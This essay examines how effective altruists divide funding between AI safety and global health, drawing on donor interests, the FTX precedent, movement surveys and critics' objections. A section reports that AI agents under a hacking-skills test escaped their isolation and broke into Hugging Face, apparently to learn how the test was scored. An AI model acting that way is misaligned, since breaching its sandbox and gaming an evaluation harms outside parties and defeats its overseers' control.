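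Berger denies that Coefficient Giving is "the Anthropic Foundation" and says it doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also argues that philanthropists should fund scrutiny of AI because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

Anthropic made a similar argument when it explained its donation to the advocacy group Public First Action, saying that effective rules would mean "*more* scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." The policies it listed include transparency requirements for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and regulation aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some of these would burden Anthropic, but none would require a halt to development, so the donation is also consistent with the critics' prediction.

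Jaan Tallinn, who may also have a lot of money invested in AI, is probably the best counterexample. His Survival and Flourishing Fund still supports the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his priorities for the fund include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Wealth from AI therefore doesn't prevent a donor from supporting restrictions, though his example doesn't show how thousands of employees will donate.

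Some journalism on this subject has the same problem. Transformer, which has published one of the fullest accounts of the conflict, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

### The precedent of the FTX Future Fund

The movement has relied on a new technology fortune before. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund, which supported longtermist work such as AI safety, pandemic prevention and efforts to bring more people into effective altruism. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its promised grants. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

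Charities that had planned around the promised grants lost the money. Some also had to return grants the fund had already paid, because the bankruptcy estate could reclaim money for FTX's creditors. Charities that had never taken money from FTX were also hurt, because Open Philanthropy raised its bar for longtermist grants as more applicants competed for the remaining money.

Unlike FTX's wealth, Anthropic's comes from a company that sells a real product, with revenue of about $17 billion in its latest reported quarter. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody could reclaim donations of stock that employees had earned legitimately.

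The money would also come from thousands of people instead of one. Shorb says that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any single funder. But Anthropic's employees all own the same stock, so having many donors protects charities less than it seems to. Suppose twenty employees each promise a charity shares now worth $300,000, or $6 million in all. If the price halves before they give, the charity receives $3 million, the same as if one donor had promised all the shares. If they give the shares now and the charity sells them at once, it keeps the $6 million whatever happens to the price.

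## The dispute over how large the AI share should be

Effective altruists disagree about how much of their money should go to AI safety. Surveys and votes within the movement show roughly how opinions differ, but the people who take part control very little of the money.

### What effective altruists say they want

In Rethink Priorities' latest survey on causes, from 2024, about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should receive. The five options ranged from no resources to "top priority". *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of the results, reports nearly equal ratings for AI risk and global health.

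| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |

Global health was clearly ahead in the first of these surveys, in 2015, but AI risk has gained steadily since then. Between 2022 and 2024, only AI risk and animal welfare rose, while biosecurity slipped but stayed near the top.

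Respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources between broad categories. The next table compares their answers with Moore's estimate of where the money went in 2025.

| Category | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged | Money moved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term help for people | 37% | 30% | 46% | 50% (global health) |
| Longtermist causes, including catastrophic risks | 35% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
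| Near-term help for animals | 24% | not given | not given | 10% |

On average, respondents wanted somewhat more money to go to catastrophic risks than in 2025, and more than twice as much to go to animals. But the category that includes AI also includes pandemics and nuclear war, so the survey doesn't show how large an AI share respondents want. They also disagreed widely, and every category had some respondents who wanted to give it everything and others who wanted to give it nothing.

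Nobody knows how well the sample represents the movement. About 40% fewer people took part than in 2022, and Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged members are the most likely to skip the survey. Less engaged members favour global health and are also more likely to do good mainly by donating (38% of them, against 17% of the highly engaged), so a survey of donors alone might lean further towards global health. The respondents were mostly white men with a median age of 31. The survey doesn't reach people who have left the movement or families who receive bed nets, and it gives every answer equal weight regardless of how much the respondent donates.

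### Votes on the Forum

By contrast, no organisation devoted to AI safety won money in the votes held each winter from 2023 to 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Users ranked charities to decide which would receive a small shared fund. Tremlett (2025), in *Donation Election 2025 Winners*, reports that 314 people voted that year, awarding $6,694 to the EA Animal Welfare Fund and $4,260 each to the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation. The year before, 485 voters chose Rethink Priorities and the same two animal groups, according to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024).

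The votes concern the next few thousand dollars and the survey concerned the whole budget, so they don't contradict each other. Someone could want AI safety to have the largest share and still vote for the Shrimp Welfare Project because Coefficient Giving already pays for AI safety. Existing funding can't be the whole explanation, though, since the Shrimp Welfare Project won while reporting that existing donors were expected to cover its core plans. The result also depends on which groups were candidates. The rules in EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)* required a group to post about its funding needs in a particular week and to have charitable status in the United States or Britain, or a sponsor that did.

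In January 2026, Forum users also voted on what to debate next. The scores below, from *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)* (Tremlett, 2026), are net totals of upvotes and downvotes, so they don't show how many people voted.

| Proposed statement (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Democratic backsliding is now more urgent than traditional longtermist concerns | 59 |
| Policy work on AI safety is more effective than technical work | 36 |
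| If AI goes well for humans, it will go well for other sentient beings | 28 |
| Effective altruism focuses too much on AI | 23 |
| Work against weapons of mass destruction saves more lives than GiveWell's top charities | 21 |
| Effective altruists give too little weight to longer AI timelines | 20 |

A high score shows that people wanted to debate a statement, possibly to argue against it. The Forum eventually debated the third statement, though two of the other proposals would have addressed the size of the AI share more directly.

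### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The organisation had ranked AI risk first for years, but now thought AGI might arrive by about 2030 and wanted most of its new work to reflect that. Its existing advice on other causes stayed online.

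Some readers welcomed the candour. Others worried about newcomers, because 80,000 Hours had long been one of the most common ways for people to discover effective altruism, and a student who cared about malaria or factory farming would now find a site mainly about AI. Critics also feared that if AGI took much longer to arrive, the movement would look foolish and have fewer people working on other causes.

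The change affects donors even though 80,000 Hours isn't a large funder. If more able people look for work in AI safety, donors will find more to fund there, and charities in other causes may find it harder to recruit.

Later that year William MacAskill urged the whole movement to take on "the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well". Some members replied that effective altruism can do a great deal of good without being at the intellectual frontier. By 2026 others, who work on different causes, said they got less out of the community professionally and socially than they had four years earlier, though their values hadn't changed. The EA Forum's list of past events, last edited in October 2026, includes an "EA and AI Debate Week" for that year.

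### The case for a large share

Supporters of a large AI share point first to the speed of progress. Berger, the former sceptic from global health, writes that at the start of each of the last few years he half expected AI progress to slow, though he accepted that it might not, and each year it continued. He admits that colleagues who expected AGI soon have predicted events better than he has. Models have reached many benchmarks sooner than most expert forecasters expected, and METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the models.

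Berger cautions in a footnote that investors also create bubbles by expecting recent gains to continue. He is one sceptic whose forecasts were too low, which is a good reason for him to revise them but doesn't show how long the trend will last.

The second argument is that AI systems have begun to do real damage without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. People who worry about loss of control had predicted this general kind of behaviour, and the incident is strong evidence that developers can lose control of their agents for a time. It is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because a breach at one company is far from a catastrophe and the agents were being tested for exactly this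 skill.

Supporters also argue that the problem has very few funders for its size. Berger told Smith that the infrastructure of groups like Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, but these have struggled to keep staff.

Timing strengthens the case for a larger AI share. Governments and AI companies may settle their most important rules and habits within a few years, and money given later will have less influence. Experts take years to train, and Berger hopes regulators will one day hire some of the people donors support now. Malaria is also urgent, but donors will probably still be able to buy bed nets in five years.

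The dispute is about when to spend as well as how much. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to give over ten years and wants to divide it equally between AI safety and malaria nets. If it gives AI safety $40 million of the $50 million it spends in the first five years and $10 million of the $50 million it spends in the next five, the AI share is 80% in the first period and 50% overall. Nets receive $15 million less in the first five years than they would under an even split. At $5,000 per life, about 3,000 people die whom the foundation could have saved, and it saves about 3,000 others later if costs don't change. A high AI share in 2026 might therefore reflect a decision about timing.

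### People who are dying now

The most natural objection to a large AI share begins with those 3,000 people. In December 2025 the Against Malaria Foundation reported a funding gap of $462 million for projects it had approved or expected to approve, according to Tremlett. At the $4,100 per death averted that GiveWell estimated for its largest bed-net grant, that sum would prevent about 110,000 deaths. GiveWell's $276 million has probably filled much of the gap since, but the gap shows how much proven work can lack funding. On this view, people in danger have a claim on anyone who can cheaply help them, and slightly lowering the odds of a future disaster doesn't cancel that claim.

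Defenders of AI spending reply that an AI catastrophe would also kill real people, many of them alive today. A charity knows which households received nets, but no one can tell which children would otherwise have died, so both causes aim to save statistical lives rather than identifiable people.

That reply is sound but incomplete, because an AI grant is still much less likely to succeed than a grant for bed nets. A donor who gives extra weight to nearly certain help, or to people already in danger, has a reason to prefer nets, and a higher estimate of AI risk may not outweigh it.

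In 2026, some effective altruists criticised Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, saying the money would do more good over ten years in AI safety, biosecurity or the defence of American democracy.

### Whether society will have time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing a method, building products with it and adopting those products as separate steps. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took a generation or more. They expect hospitals, courts and banks to be even slower to hand decisions to AI when a mistake could kill or ruin people. In the meantime, regulators, insurers and security engineers can find and fix problems.

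If they are right, donors have more time and less reason to give AI an unusually large share. They also warn that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence, such as concentrating the technology in a few hands, could make society more fragile. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit harm whatever its source.

The obvious counterexample is the Hugging Face attack, which happened after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The agents did their damage from inside a developer's own test, without hospitals or banks having to adopt them. A system that could escape, copy itself or help someone build a pathogen might cause harm long before most businesses had learned to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's defenders could answer that the breach was a failure of ordinary computer security, and that companies know how to restrict what a program can access.

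The two sides agree more about what to fund than about how much. Coefficient Giving's funding for respirators and outbreak detection is resilience work, and Berger says its AI staff support projects that look useful across many possible futures. A donor persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still fund some evaluation of AI systems and a good deal of security work, but would drop the assumption that the next three years are decisive.

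### Harms that AI already causes

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to the choice of problem. She argues that talk of future superintelligence distracts people from the harm AI companies do today by releasing biased systems, paying workers badly to label data and filter disturbing material, and using artists' work without consent. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies that, in their view, includes effective altruism and longtermism. They want engineers to build limited systems for defined purposes, because people can test such systems properly.

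Effective altruists usually answer that AI's present harms are real but smaller than a catastrophe, and that other people already work on them. The point about other people's work is a fair application of the neglectedness test. The claim about size is less complete, because AI safety donors rarely publish an estimate for present harms alongside their own grants. They could make one, since a campaign for data workers' pay has a cost and a number of beneficiaries, and GiveWell already has a method for valuing gains in income.

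Such a comparison might still not satisfy Gebru, who holds companies responsible for wrongs against particular people. A wrong can call for a remedy even when the same money would do more good elsewhere. The two sides share some common ground, since requiring companies to disclose how they train and test their systems could help with both present and future harms.

### Whether safety money speeds up AI

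Gebru has also argued that money given in the name of AI safety helped build the industry that safety advocates warn about. The best-known case is the $30 million that Good Ventures' founders gave to OpenAI in 2017. Safety research can also help the industry grow. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop a method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT pleasant enough for a mass market.

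Training programmes raise a similar question. According to Berger, MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies. Their work may make those companies' systems safer, but it may also make the systems easier to sell and give the companies a reputation for care that helps them with customers and regulators.

Supporters reply that companies would have built powerful AI anyway, given the profits available, and that a world with the same systems and fewer safety researchers would be worse. This is plausible now that the industry spends far more than any charity, but less convincing for the early years, when a few million dollars and a few dozen people could change a company's prospects. The objection is much stronger against some grants than others. Measuring what a finished model can do, or stockpiling masks, does little to help developers, whereas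 research that makes models follow instructions better is valuable to anyone selling them. A donor who takes the danger seriously can choose AI grants that give developers less help, without necessarily giving less money.

### Who ought to pay

Many people think that AI companies should pay to make their own products safe, as drug companies pay for trials, and that governments should check the results. Charitable funding may let the companies avoid some of that expense. For example, when OpenAI needed outside experts to investigate the Hugging Face attack, it could call on Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving the previous November.

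Donors can reply, as Berger does, that governments move slowly. They can also reply that governments may not pay for something even if they ought to. Governments ought to buy bed nets, for example, but GiveWell still funds the nets and lowers its estimate of the grant's benefit to account for the chance that someone else would pay.

Donors to AI safety could do the same more openly than they do now. The deduction should be large for work that companies need for their own products, such as stopping a model from giving customers bad answers. It should be much smaller for work that companies would rather nobody did, such as publishing evidence against them. On this reasoning the objection supports a smaller budget for some technical research, and it supports independent scrutiny as one of the better uses of what remains. (Scrutiny has its own difficulty when the donors own shares in the companies.)

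### Donors who came for global poverty

Effective altruists often introduce the movement with bed nets and the thought experiment of a drowning child, but many of its most active members end up working on AI. Critics call this a bait and switch. In a 2019 survey by Rethink Priorities, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% (about a quarter of all respondents) had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

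The figures show people moving towards AI, but they may be moving because an argument persuaded them. Karnofsky and Berger both came to AI from GiveWell, after years of doubt and with access to the best evidence on global health. Donors to malaria charities don't have to give to AI safety, and anyone who donates to GiveWell's top charities can be sure the money will go to health programmes.

Social pressure is harder to rule out. Highly engaged members favour AI more than others do, perhaps because they have thought about it longer, because friends and employers they admire have influenced them, or because people who prefer global health have drifted away. Following individuals over time would help separate these explanations, but Rethink Priorities could match fewer than a quarter of its 2022 respondents to answers in 2024. It had already warned in 2019 against reading too much into the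 link between involvement and choice of cause.

The bait-and-switch accusation is strongest against an organisation that recruits people with one cause while hoping to move them to another. 80,000 Hours made itself less open to that accusation by announcing its priorities publicly, but this also made it less useful to people with other interests.

### A few rich people decide

Coefficient Giving moved over $1 billion in 2025, most of it from one couple, while the Forum's voters distributed about $15,000. Critics find it undemocratic that so few people decide how much protection the world gets from a danger that could affect everyone, or which children receive a bed net. The objection is stronger for AI because donors also fund policy work that could shape laws.

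Berger defends philanthropy's freedom to act without majority support. He told Smith that this freedom is also part of why Coefficient Giving funds global health, where the people who benefit can't vote in the donors' countries and aren't profitable customers. His argument is a reason not to let voters choose every grant, but a donor with worse judgement could make the same argument, so it doesn't explain why these particular donors should choose instead.

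It is also unclear whether more democracy within the movement would shrink the AI share. In the 2024 survey, even the average respondent wanted slightly more for catastrophic risks than donors provided in 2025. Members and funders differed most clearly over animals, and they may also differ over American democracy. It was the most popular topic in the Forum's 2026 vote, but Berger said Coefficient Giving doesn't spend more on it partly because it is less neglected than other problems. Nobody has held a vote among everyone these decisions affect, and such a vote could produce quite a different result.

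### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of these disputes are about facts, and evidence could change the minds of donors who are willing to say in advance what findings would persuade them.

| Question of fact | Evidence that could move donors |
|---|---|
| Will AI keep improving quickly? | Results on new and harder tests, and forecasts checked against what happened |
| Will people hand important work to AI quickly? | How long hospitals, banks and governments take to let agents act without supervision |
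| Can developers control their agents? | Whether breaches continue after companies tighten security, and how much harm they do |
| Does safety funding speed up AI? | Where the people and methods it supports end up, compared with similar ones that it rejected |
| Would someone else pay? | What companies and governments do when a charity leaves a gap |

Berger has already changed his mind on the first question in response to evidence. Donors who expect rapid progress would be fairer to the other side if they also said how long a slowdown would have to last before they cut the AI share.

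Other disputes are about values. Donors disagree about whether people who may never exist count as much as people who are ill today, whether near-certain help deserves extra weight, whether repairing a wrong comes before preventing a larger harm, and who has the right to decide. Measurements can't settle these questions, but donors may change their answers after seeing what a principle implies or hearing from the people affected, as GiveWell did when it raised its moral weights after the survey in Ghana and Kenya.

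In the 2024 survey, respondents who thought the long-term future mattered most, or who were comfortable with long odds, tended to rate AI risk higher and global health lower. Opinion on longtermism was split, with one cluster in favour and another against. Average agreement with longtermism fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024, while support for work on AI risk rose. The most likely explanation is that people changed their beliefs about AI more than their ethics, though the two samples contained different people.

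The factual questions can determine whether a donor who cares only about people alive today should put AI safety or malaria nets first. For a committed longtermist, they mostly affect which AI grants to make and how soon. Biosecurity is less divisive, since support for it had little connection with any of the philosophical views in the survey.

Donors also disagree about how much to trust mainstream experts. Respondents who rated AI risk highly were less willing to defer to them. If most economists or computer scientists concluded that AI would spread slowly, a donor who defers to experts would probably reduce the AI share, while one who thinks the experts have underestimated AI before might leave it unchanged.
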